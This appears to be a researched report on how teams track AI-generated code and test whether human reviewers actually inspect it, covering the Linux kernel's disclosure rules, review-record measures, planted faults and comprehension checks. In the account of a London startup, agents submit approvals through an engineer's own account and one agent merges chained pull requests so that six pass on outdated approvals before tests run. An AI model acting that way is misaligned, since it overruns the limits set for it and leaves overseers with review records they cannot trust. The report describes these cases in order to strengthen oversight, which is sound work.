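The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried both recording which code was generated and naming a person who answers for it, but kept only the second. Late in 2025, developers learned that Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer, had submitted a patch written entirely by a large language model (LLM) without disclosing it. The patch had gone through review and testing but still contained a performance regression. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that the patch had not been properly reviewed, partly because it had no label. Singh and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that a label would have prevented the problem.

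In early 2026 the kernel's documentation began to require an "Assisted-by" trailer giving the agent's name and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, cut this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave maintainers little information. Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the trailer. He wrote that not everyone used it and that it wasn't clear why the project was collecting the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the trailer was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel.

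By October he had changed his mind, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* gives the numbers behind the change. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changesets in the cycle for version 7.3 had the trailer, about 10%, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used LLMs. Some contributors had never read the rule, others kept quiet for fear of a backlash, and few maintainers asked. At the kernel's annual Maintainers Summit on 8 October, attendees agreed to abandon the trailer. They suggested that contributors use the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, to explain how they made the patches.

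The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer mentions the trailer, but its rules on responsibility are unchanged. An AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person submitting the code must review everything that was generated, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

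The kernel's experience is a warning about voluntary labels. If only one in ten developers marks generated code when asked, and the team measures review only on the marked changes, the result could overstate how well the team reviews generated code, because developers who follow the labelling rule may well be the ones who follow the review rules too. Companies have an advantage over the kernel because they can choose their developers' tools and have those tools record which code was generated. They also need to answer Layton's question about what the information is for. Measuring review and finding generated code during an incident are both good reasons to collect it, but if a team plans to do neither, probably only about one in ten of its developers will label their code.

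### Who explains it at night

The provenance of a piece of code doesn't change, but who can explain it and switch it off changes whenever somebody resigns or teams reorganise. A sign-off is closer to provenance because it identifies the person who vouched for a patch on the day she submitted it, and she may have left by the time it fails. The kernel's developers look up current maintainers separately, with a script. Companies should also record provenance and current responsibility separately, particularly since Rahman and colleagues' respondents paused reviews over unclear ownership more often when the code was AI-authored.

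The following would be a workable minimum, filled in for the ticket company's nightly job.

| Field | Entry for the nightly job | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Identifier of the final merged commit | Connects the record to the code that went live |
| Origin | Generated (the other values are mixed, handwritten and unknown) | Lets the team count and compare |
| Tool | Agent and model version | Finds related code if the tool proves faulty |
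| Request | "Delete abandoned baskets every night", with a link to the transcript | Shows what the developer wanted |
| Instructed by | The developer's name | Shows whether a later review was independent |
| Checks | Agent's tests passed; nobody read the code; no trial on paid baskets | Tells responders what they can't assume |
| Owner | The payments team's on-call rota | Gives responders somebody to call |

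Software can fill in the change, the tool, the link to the transcript and the developer's name. If no tool is recorded, the origin should default to "unknown", because "handwritten" would count code pasted from a chatbot as human work. A person needs to record the checks, including any that were skipped. The Linux kernel similarly requires bug fixes made with AI assistants to include an explicit statement if nobody could build or test them.

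The fields from origin to checks can go in the message of the final merged commit. The message doesn't need to include the commit's identifier, because the version-control system computes it from the commit, including the message. If the merging software writes the other fields during the merge, squashing can't remove them. The owner should be recorded in a separate file that the team can update. That entry should name a group that has agreed to explain the code, not just a manager who will take the blame. At the ticket company, for example, the head of engineering was already the nominal owner of every scheduled job but had never opened this one.

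In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends testing whether provenance survives review and integration, which takes an afternoon. A developer has an agent write a small change, edits a few of its lines, merges it in the usual way and then copies part of it into another file. A colleague who wasn't involved starts from a line of the live code and tries to find the request that produced it and the person who owns it. She will probably succeed for the original file, but for the copy she may find only the name of the person who pasted it. The team then knows how far to trust its records for code that people have moved.

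## Reading review records for signs of approval without inspection

Once a team can identify its generated code, it can search its review records for signs that people approved that code without inspecting it. The records contain accounts, times, comments and commits, which can show that a review is missing but not that a reviewer read anything. As Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature*, a careful reading, a quick click and an automatic merging rule can all produce the same "approved and merged" record.

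The table lists six measures in the order in which a team would compute them. All of them cover merged generated changes only.

| Measure | Formula | Main false reading |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | Changes that no person reviewed before the merge ÷ all changes | Assuming that the developer didn't read the code on her own screen |
| Independent review | Changes reviewed by someone who neither wrote them nor instructed the agent ÷ all changes | Taking an account for a person |
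| Implied reading speed | Lines changed ÷ hours from the review request to the first approval | Taking a slow approval for a careful one |
| Approval without comment | Approved changes on which no reviewer wrote anything ÷ all approved changes | Taking silence for inattention |
| Commits after approval | Approved changes with a commit between the last approval and the merge ÷ all approved changes | Counting routine updates as new code |
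| Run of approvals | Number of changes in a row that one reviewer approved without requesting a correction | Blaming the reviewer for a run of good code |

### Who reviewed the change

The first measure is a simple count that excludes bots. In Duma and colleagues' sample, agents wrote 71.58% of the review comments on agents' pull requests, so a team that treats any comment as a review will greatly overstate how much reviewing people did.

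*Towards a taxonomy of code review smells* (Doğan and Tüzün, 2022) groups changes that nobody reviewed with changes that only their author reviewed. Together, these made up about 35% of 226,292 changes merged in eight open-source projects before coding agents came into use. The share was 4% in Qt, whose guidelines tell developers not to approve their own changes, and 60% in LibreOffice, whose guidelines allow core developers to do so. A high share may therefore reflect a project's rules more than how carefully its reviewers work.

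Independent review is harder to count, because an agent can act through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this at a London fintech startup, where Manji is the technical lead and works with two other engineers. From 3 October 2026, the company's repository blocked any merge into the main branch unless it had both a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Manji checked the platform's records for every merge in the next two weeks, apart from routine ones by a dependency bot, and all 263 met both conditions. But in 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from Manji's own account, and saved transcripts showed that an agent had submitted all 71 approvals. In 57 of these cases, the change also carried an agent's markers, so an agent had helped to produce it and an agent had submitted its approval, although the record showed two people.

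Some of those 71 changes may still have been inspected. Manji writes that some of the approvals passed on decisions he had made and that he had left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which. The other 192 merges are uncertain too, because one engineer told him that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, which the engineer checked before posting. The evidence covers two weeks at one small company, and Manji was studying his own conduct, but the same thing can happen wherever agents use developers' logins. He proposes giving each agent its own account and requiring approval from a listed person, which would make the count of independent reviews meaningful again. He had not yet done this when he wrote.

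### How fast the approval came

If a reviewer at the ticket company approves the nightly job's forty lines 30 seconds after the developer requests a review, her implied reading speed is 4,800 lines an hour. This is the slowest she could have read the whole change in that time, since she may have spent some of the 30 seconds on something else, such as finishing another task. If even this speed is faster than anyone can read code, she didn't read all of the change after the request.

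A long wait before approval is almost no evidence that anyone inspected the code. A reviewer who approves a change after six hours may have spent the afternoon studying it, or may have left it in a queue and then approved it without reading it.

Fast approvals can have innocent explanations. The reviewer may have read the code beforehand, as a draft or at the developer's desk. The change may also consist largely of renamed files or dependency lists that nobody would read line by line. A team should leave these out of the line count. Repeat approvals can look suspiciously fast as well. At Manji's company, the platform cancelled an approval whenever somebody changed the code afterwards. One engineer said approving again was "close to zero effort" when the update hadn't altered the changes already reviewed. The formula therefore uses the first approval. For later ones, the team should count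 only the lines that changed since the reviewer last approved.

Review time should be measured from the request for review, not from when the pull request opens, because developers and agents often open one before the work is finished. The team also has to choose a review speed above which approvals are flagged. At 2,000 lines an hour a reviewer has 1.8 seconds per line, which is too little to think about most code, but there is no exact speed at which reading becomes skimming. The threshold also works poorly on small changes. It flags a thousand-line change approved within half an hour, but it flags a forty-line change only if the approval comes within 72 seconds, so it misses a reviewer who approves the change after two minutes without looking at it.

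### Approvals without comment

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write. Doğan and Tüzün surveyed 32 experienced practitioners, and all of them agreed that lax "looks good to me" reviews were a bad practice. But Doğan and Tüzün left these reviews out of their automatic counts because many of the practitioners doubted that software could detect them. One said that he sometimes found no fault in a change and approved it immediately, which the definition would wrongly count as a lax review.

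Silent approval was also common before agents wrote much code. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) found reviews without comments on 64.7% of the pull requests studied in five large software projects. In a manual examination, superficial reviews were 3.5 times as frequent among the silent reviews as among those with comments. Silence is therefore a weak warning sign. Developers also added more commits after silent approvals, but they did not reopen the associated issues significantly more often, so that measure showed no harm from silent reviews.

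Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* gives a second baseline. Graphite sells a code review tool, so it has an interest in making ordinary reviews look shallow. In its data, which begin in January 2023, reviewers approved 46% of merged pull requests without writing a word, and another 19% had fewer than three words across all their reviews. The 65% in the title combines these two groups, so the figure to compare with Gön and colleagues' 64.7% is 46%, and the near match between 65% and 64.7% is a coincidence.

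With baselines of 46% and 65%, a team that finds silent approvals on half of its generated changes can't tell much from that alone. It should compare that figure with the one for its own handwritten changes. It should also count by pull request rather than by approval. Graphite found that 16% of merged pull requests had an approval without comment as well as earlier comments or requests for changes, so the reviewer may just have been confirming that the author had dealt with them.

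*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that 5,015 of 7,191 agent pull requests to popular Python projects had no comments or discussion. Projects had merged about 94% of the 4,762 that were no longer open. About 37% of those 4,762 made the code more complex, and only 3% made it simpler. Hasan and colleagues concluded that the accepted and rejected changes were too similar to explain why projects merged some and not others.

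Their own figures suggest some selection. OpenAI's agent Codex had opened 4,557 of the 4,762. Of its rejected changes, 54% increased complexity and 47% added warnings from a code-quality tool, compared with 36% and 30% of its accepted changes. With 192 rejections, gaps that wide are unlikely to be due to chance. Somebody may have looked at these changes without commenting, or rejected them because tests failed. Size could also explain the gaps, if large changes tend both to add complexity and to be unwelcome. A decision made without comment therefore isn't necessarily arbitrary, although a merge rate above 90% hardly suggests close scrutiny.

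Rejections are also poor evidence of inspection. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, manually examined 353 rejected agent pull requests. Only 35.7% showed a technical failure, 31.2% had been closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. In 15.4% of the 364 merged pull requests they also examined, a reviewer had prompted revisions or added commits. That share varied greatly by agent; it was 29 of 49 for GitHub Copilot and 1 of 167 for Codex. Two teams that use different agents may therefore have different shares even if they review equally carefully.

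### Reporting a range

Suppose the ticket company merged 200 AI-generated changes last quarter. Thirty had no reviewer. Reviewers approved another sixty without comment, so quickly that they would have had to read over 2,000 lines an hour to check all the code.

Thirty of the 200 changes, or 15%, certainly had no review. Another sixty are in doubt, and if nobody inspected any of them, the total rises to 90, or 45%. The company should report a range of at least 15% and possibly as much as 45%, because any single figure in between would rest on a guess about the sixty.

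Asking the reviewers can narrow the range. If drafts or chat messages confirm that they had read twenty of the sixty beforehand, the upper figure falls to 35%. The true share could still be higher than the upper figure, because some of the other 110 changes, which drew a comment or a slower approval, may have sat in a queue for a day before somebody approved them unread.

The 15% is the share of changes in which no reviewer took part. The company can't say that it accepted all thirty of these changes without any check, because the developers may have read some of them themselves, and automated tests may have been able to reject them.

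### Commits after approval

An approval covers the code as it stood when the reviewer approved it. GitHub records which commit each approval refers to, so a team can check whether it merged that version.

Most commits made after approval are less alarming than they look. In the just under three weeks after Manji's team adopted its approval rule, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed. In 29 cases, somebody had only brought the pull request up to date with the main branch. In 51, somebody had rewritten the branch's history, which removed the approved commit and may or may not have changed the code. The other 26 were plainly new commits on top of approved work. Counting all 106 as unreviewed edits would exaggerate the problem, and a team can settle the 51 unclear cases by comparing the code before and after. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull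 requests again before the merge.

If the platform cancels outdated approvals, this measure should be close to zero on the branches where the setting applies, so the team should look at the other branches. On 14 October, an agent at Manji's company merged seven pull requests into one another's working branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so six went through on approvals of older versions, before the required tests had started. The company's rules didn't cover those branches. A reviewer did approve the combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, before it reached the main branch, but the record doesn't show how closely the reviewer read it.

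Reviewers sometimes approve a change on the condition of a further commit that never arrives. One engineer approved two pull requests on condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. This measure would not have detected the problem. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge, rather than in the text of an approval.

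### Runs of approvals

A long run of approvals may mean that a reviewer has stopped looking, or that the code was good. The run is more surprising if she normally objects often. If she requests changes on one pull request in twenty and each outcome is independent of the last, the chance that she approves any given twenty in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If she normally objects to one in five, it is about 1%. In the same weeks at Manji's company, reviewers requested changes on 18 of 344 pull requests, close to one in twenty, so a run of twenty approvals there would be very weak evidence that a reviewer had stopped looking.

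The team should also check who is reviewing whose work. Doğan and Tüzün call two people "review buddies" when one reviews at least half of the other's changes, which is hard to avoid on a team of three. They found that 150 of 492 developers with more than 50 contributions had a buddy in four projects that used the review tool Gerrit, compared with 3 of 59 in four projects on GitHub. For generated code, the team should count the developer who instructed the agent as the author, because counting the agent's account would hide the relationship.

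### Whether reviewers become less careful

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether people scrutinise agents' code less as they get used to it. From January to July 2025 public records of projects with at least 100 stars, they selected the 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more agent pull requests. These people had submitted 11,429 reviews. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results.

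Reviewers marked 27.9% of the first tenth of their reviews as approvals and 42.4% of the last tenth. These are shares of reviews, not of merged changes, since one pull request can receive several reviews. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approval rates rose for 52% of the reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for the rest.

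The size of the pull requests hardly changed, so the longer waits would have cut a typical implied reading speed by about 70%. A team that tracked only that measure would have thought its reviewers were becoming more careful, even though they were commenting less. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests spent longer in queues and got less active reading, but they did not directly measure reading time.

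Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers relaxed by reflex after many uneventful approvals. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same showed no such drop. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned that the agents deserved more trust would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

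This argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but a reviewer who reads better code just as closely will also find less to comment on. The companies behind the four main agents updated all of them during 2025. The fall in comments is therefore about as consistent with justified trust as with habituation.

Yu and colleagues also compared approval rates for people's pull requests in the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's, 30.7% against 37.8%. By June they approved it about ten percentage points more often. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general, but approvals would also rise for agents alone if the agents had improved.

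A further analysis linked the rise to each reviewer's experience and not to the date, which would suggest that better agents were not the cause. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and a median of 17 reviews per person provided little data to separate the two effects. Some reviewers may also have learned to give agents better-defined tasks, in which case their experience would have led to better code.

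Other studies have found more discussion of generated code than of human code. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's did. These results suggest that people did not ignore agents' code from the start, but they don't contradict Yu and colleagues, because a reviewer can start out stricter with agents and relax later.

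*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether the wording of comments reveals declining care. It covers the same 400 people and 11,429 reviews as the first study, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings. Four measures of wording, including technical detail and whether a comment asked for something to be done, showed no significant decline with experience. Comments also stayed about the same length, averaging 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were as specific as before. That would fit people who read properly and found fewer faults, or people who read only some of the changes but read those properly.

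The follow-up did find, using a language model's numerical representation of the text, that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict. Yu and colleagues suggest monitoring reviewers this way. That would be premature, because their best classifier scored 0.74 at telling later comments from earlier ones, while always guessing "later" scores 0.71. The comments may also have changed because the projects had moved on to different work. Where approvals and technical detail did move together, approvals tended to change first, so the wording would give little early warning.

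The two studies show that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not why. Records of faults found after merging could help explain the change, as could planting defects for reviewers to find, but Yu and colleagues had neither. They argue that the practical outcome is the same whatever the reason. That is clearly wrong about the number of faults that reach production, because reviewers may check better code less closely without letting more faults through. But they have a point about incident response, because a reviewer who read less of the code can explain less of it, even if she was right to trust it.

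### When a measure becomes a target

If managers set targets for these measures, people can meet them without reading any more code. Before agents arrived, some senior developers were already accepting each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process", according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners? (2023)*. Two developers who do this will have no unreviewed changes and a perfect rate of independent review. Agents make this even easier because they can submit the approvals.

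A reviewer can lower her implied reading speed by waiting an hour before she approves a change. Splitting the change into smaller ones also lowers it. If a developer requests reviews of ten hundred-line changes at nine o'clock and a colleague approves them all at ten, each approval implies a speed of 100 lines an hour, although the colleague had a thousand lines to read in that hour. Adding up everything that one person approves in a day would expose this, unless she spreads out her approvals.

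Reviewers who are given a target for comments will write comments to meet it. The blog post *"LGTM" isn't automatically a bad code review comment* (2024) objects to remarks that reviewers write only to prove they have looked, because they waste both the author's and the reviewer's time. Writing such remarks used to take some effort, but an agent can now draft them. Before the merges of 14 October at Manji's company, one engineer approved eight pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer may have read everything beforehand, but the length of the reviews does not show that.

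To avoid commits after approval, a developer can put late edits in a separate pull request, or a reviewer can approve the new version without opening it. To break up a long run of approvals, a reviewer can ask for a variable name change in every tenth review.

A team can reduce these temptations by using the measures to choose which changes to investigate and keeping them out of performance reviews. Manji also suggests occasionally asking reviewers what they read and what they leave to the tools. One of his engineers answered, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." An engineer would have good reason not to admit this if a bonus depended on the answer.

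## Testing whether reviewers catch faults and understand what they approve

A team can't tell from review records whether a reviewer would have noticed a serious fault or could explain the code if it failed, so it has to test for both. It can plant faults and count how many its reviewers find, which measures how well they catch faults of a known kind. It can have an expert reread a sample of merged changes to estimate how many real faults got past review. It can also ask people to explain the changes they accepted, to learn who could help in an incident.

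### Planting faults

A team's own history is a good source of seeded defects. The engineer who coordinates the test can take a fault that once caused an incident, or undo an old bug fix, and work it into a change. The change should be of ordinary size and complexity, because reviewers in Singh and colleagues' study tended to let more faults through in complex code. To resemble an agent's mistakes, the planted code should be tidy, pass its tests and do the wrong thing. The ticket company's nightly job would be a good choice. The coordinator should run the automated tests on each planted change beforehand, because if the tests catch the fault, she can't learn whether a reviewer would have.

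Medical researchers have run this kind of test in real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at one hospital over nine months. The researchers gave the cases fictitious names and records, blocked them from official use, and revealed that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case.

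A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted fault. The coordinator should therefore also plant changes without faults, which serve the same purpose as the fifty healthy cases, and count how often reviewers reject them.

A planted fault must not be able to reach production, and relying on someone to close the pull request in time isn't safe enough. The coordinator can add a required check that blocks every change on a private list of planted changes, no matter who approves it. The check should show as pending until the reviewer has decided, because a visible failure would reveal the fault. A second person should have a copy of the list in case the coordinator is away.

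The coordinator should first try the block on a harmless change and check that it also covers merges into other working branches, which the rules at Manji's company left out. Another developer's agent might copy planted code from the repository into its own work, so she should delete the branch once the review ends and search the codebase for the planted lines a few weeks later.

A reviewer has detected the fault if, before approving, she names it or asks for a correction that would remove it. If she rejects the change because it is too large, she has stopped the fault without finding it, and the coordinator should count that separately. The coordinator should also check whether the reviewer's objection alone would have blocked the merge since, as Jarmak notes, a review can record a rejection and still let the change go ahead.

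### How many faults to plant

Suppose the ticket company's reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults. Their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 12 or more, and if it were 81%, only a 2.5% chance of finding 12 or fewer. A test with 20 faults therefore can't distinguish reviewers who miss most of the serious faults from reviewers who miss one in five.

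If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted faults, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. Halving its width again takes about four times as many faults, since 240 of 400 gives 55% to 65%. Comparisons also need many faults. If reviewers catch 70% of faults in handwritten code and 60% in generated code, the company would have to plant about 350 faults in each kind of code to have an 80% chance of showing a difference.

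These intervals assume that the results are independent. If one engineer reviews half the planted changes, or ten of the faults are variations on the same mistake, the real uncertainty is greater. At half an hour per review, 100 planted faults also take 50 hours of reviewers' time, plus the time needed to write the faults.

### Why frequent planting flatters reviewers

Planting all the faults in one month to save time would probably make a team's reviewers look better than they are, because faults would be more common than usual. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people searching images become much less accurate when their target is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

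Evans and colleagues found the same pattern among specialists. The cases they inserted into routine screening raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 inserted cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

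The two settings differed in how common cancer was, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. They did worse in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

How often each kind of target appears also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items of the kinds that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the kinds that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

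Suppose four of the ticket company's 200 generated changes in a quarter, or 2%, contain a serious fault. If the coordinator plants 20 faulty changes and 20 clean ones, 24 of 240 are faulty, or 10%, and reviewers who have just found two faults in a week will look harder for a third. If she plants four of each, about 4% are faulty, which is closer to the usual 2%, but she needs five quarters to reach 20 planted faults and more than six years to reach 100. A small team can't get a result that is quick, precise and realistic all at once. A quick result measures what its reviewers can do when they expect faults.

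Planting faults can also improve the reviewing it measures. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones. For about half the students, every added trial contained a T, and for the rest, half of the added trials did. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials than they did without the added trials. Later experiments suggested that this happened because the target seemed more common, not because of the feedback, and that the added trials helped only with targets that closely resembled the planted ones.

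Airports in many countries run a permanent programme of this kind, called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious guns and explosives to X-ray images of real luggage. A software team might benefit from doing the same. But if Becker and colleagues' result carries over, planting only faulty deletions will make reviewers more alert to deletions but no better at noticing excessive permissions. Their score on the planted faults will also overstate how well they catch other kinds of fault. Varying the planted faults reduces both problems.

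More alert reviewers may also raise more needless objections. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only showing people bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked. This also increased false alarms, though Becker and colleagues found no such increase.

In all these experiments, people searched images. A code reviewer has to work out what a program does, and rarity could affect that more or less than it affects spotting a gun. The bias probably runs in the same direction in code review, but the radiologists' figures aren't a sound basis for correcting a software team's score.

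### The University of Minnesota's patches

The best-known attempt to plant faults in code review went badly because the reviewers hadn't agreed to it. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel for a paper on what they called "hypocrite commits", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that they sent five patches in all, from two accounts under false identities.

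The dispute began in April 2021, when patches from a separate project at the university made Greg Kroah-Hartman suspicious. He asked other developers to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that there had been nearly 400 of these since 2018. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the mainline kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The board also thought the April patches had been sent in good faith.

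The damage came from lost trust and wasted work. Once maintainers knew some of the university's patches were fakes, they had to doubt the honest ones as well, and volunteers spent time checking them. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed". One of the board's recommendations was that it write a guide to best practices with researchers, according to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

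A company has at least as much to lose, because its reviewers have to keep working with the people who planted the faults. Before the programme starts, the company should tell staff about it, including its purpose and who will see the results, and get their agreement. It can still keep secret which faults it will plant and when. To test the review of an open-source project, it also needs the maintainers' consent.

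Reviewers who know about the programme may still not be on their guard. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had all given written consent, and they still missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Each saw only about eight test cases over nine months, so they had little reason to suspect any particular case.

### Reading merged changes again

Planted faults only test reviewers on mistakes that the coordinator thought of. To learn about the faults that agents actually introduce, a team can ask an expert to review a random sample of generated changes that have been merged. The expert should know the part of the system that each change affects, since Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers who already knew the files caught subtler faults. She should have had no part in the change and should read it before she sees the first reviewer's comments. She then records each fault, its severity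 and whether the first reviewer raised it.

She should also not be told whether a change later caused trouble. Evans and colleagues cite estimates that earlier screening had missed between 10% and 35% of cancers, depending partly on whether the person looking back knew about the later diagnosis. An engineer who has just spent a night restoring deleted tickets will find the fault in the nightly job obvious, and may blame a reviewer for missing something that most people would have missed.

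Many changes may have serious faults even if a sample of them has none. Suppose the expert reads 60 changes from the past year and finds no serious faults. If 5% of all the changes had a serious fault, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%, which at 800 changes a year means 40 with serious faults. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the expert would have to read about 300 changes without finding a serious fault. For any sample without serious faults, three divided by the sample size is a good approximation of the upper limit.

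This assumes that the expert never misses a serious fault. If she finds only 60% of them, the limit after 60 clean changes rises from about 5% to about 8%. Planting a few faults in her sample, with her agreement, would give some idea of how many she misses.

A second reading of a random sample of changes is a poor way to measure how well the first reviewers catch faults, because most of the changes have no faults. In Jarmak's example from testing automated graders, a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

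The ticket company could combine the second reading with its review records, but the result would be imprecise. Suppose reviewers caught 30 serious faults during the year, and the expert finds one each in three of the 60 changes she reads. That 5% rate suggests that reviewers missed 40 of about 70 faults and caught 43%. But the interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 14%, so they may have caught as few as 21% or as many as 79%.

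The work falls to senior engineers, who have the least time to spare, and 60 changes at an hour each would take one of them more than a week. In return, the company finds real faults it can fix, and one more person has read the code. This may be more useful than planting faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each case.

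The arithmetic is valid only if the sample is random. If a team also wants an expert to look at suspiciously fast approvals, it should report those separately.

### Asking people to explain what they accepted

A reviewer can pass both of these tests and still be unable to help during an incident, because she may have found the fault in a planted change but forgotten how the real changes work. To test understanding, someone asks the person who accepted a change what it does, what it affects and how it fails. The table gives invented answers about the nightly job.

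| Question | An answer taken from the agent's summary | An answer that would help in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Deletes abandoned baskets every night | Deletes every basket that nobody has touched for thirty days, including paid ones |
| What does it touch? | The baskets table | Baskets, the tickets attached to them, and payment records, which its database account can also alter |
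| How does it fail? | Logs an error and tries again the next night | Can delete paid tickets without any error; switch it off in the scheduler and restore from backup |

Someone first has to fill in the right-hand column by reading the code and looking up the permissions. Otherwise, the questioner may mistake a confident answer for a correct one. The person answering should have the code in front of her, as she would in an incident, but only a few minutes to look at it. The questioner should wait some weeks after the merge, because a same-day answer may rely on memory that won't last. If 12 of 20 sampled changes get a useful answer, the interval is 36% to 81%, the same as for planted faults.

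She should answer without an AI system's help, and that rule needs enforcing. In a pilot for their experiment on learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, told some participants not to use AI, and 35% of them did so anyway. A stricter warning in the next pilot brought that down only to about 25%. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. A team can simply ask the questions face to face. (Engineers may well use AI during a real incident, but a test that allows it measures the AI system as much as the person.)

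Some engineers want to make this test a condition of merging. Tavantzis and colleagues call such a rule a comprehension gate and describe several versions from the articles they reviewed. One engineer would require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes into production. Another describes setting up an agent to quiz the developer about the code and block the commit until she can explain it. A third proposes a quarterly audit in which the team picks generated files that change often and tests whether two engineers can explain each one.

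A gate catches the problem before the code is in use, but it tests people while their memory is fresh. A developer can also get the answers to an agent's quiz from another agent. The audit measures what the team still knows months later, and because it requires two engineers, it allows for one of them leaving. Tavantzis and colleagues themselves call for studies of whether these practices work.

Tavantzis and colleagues advise teams to score comprehension only for the team as a whole and to keep it out of individual appraisals, because people who fear for their bonus will hide what they don't understand. But an incident responder needs to know whom to call. A team can meet both needs by recording who can explain each piece of code, without recording who failed to. For example, the list would name two people who can explain the nightly job.

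### What experiments have found about AI and understanding

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people who use AI to write code understand less of what they worked on. They gave 52 programmers two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could produce complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference in scores was statistically significant (p = 0.01), while the small difference in task time was not.

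The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. This matters during incidents, when a responder may follow each line and still not see why the system is failing.

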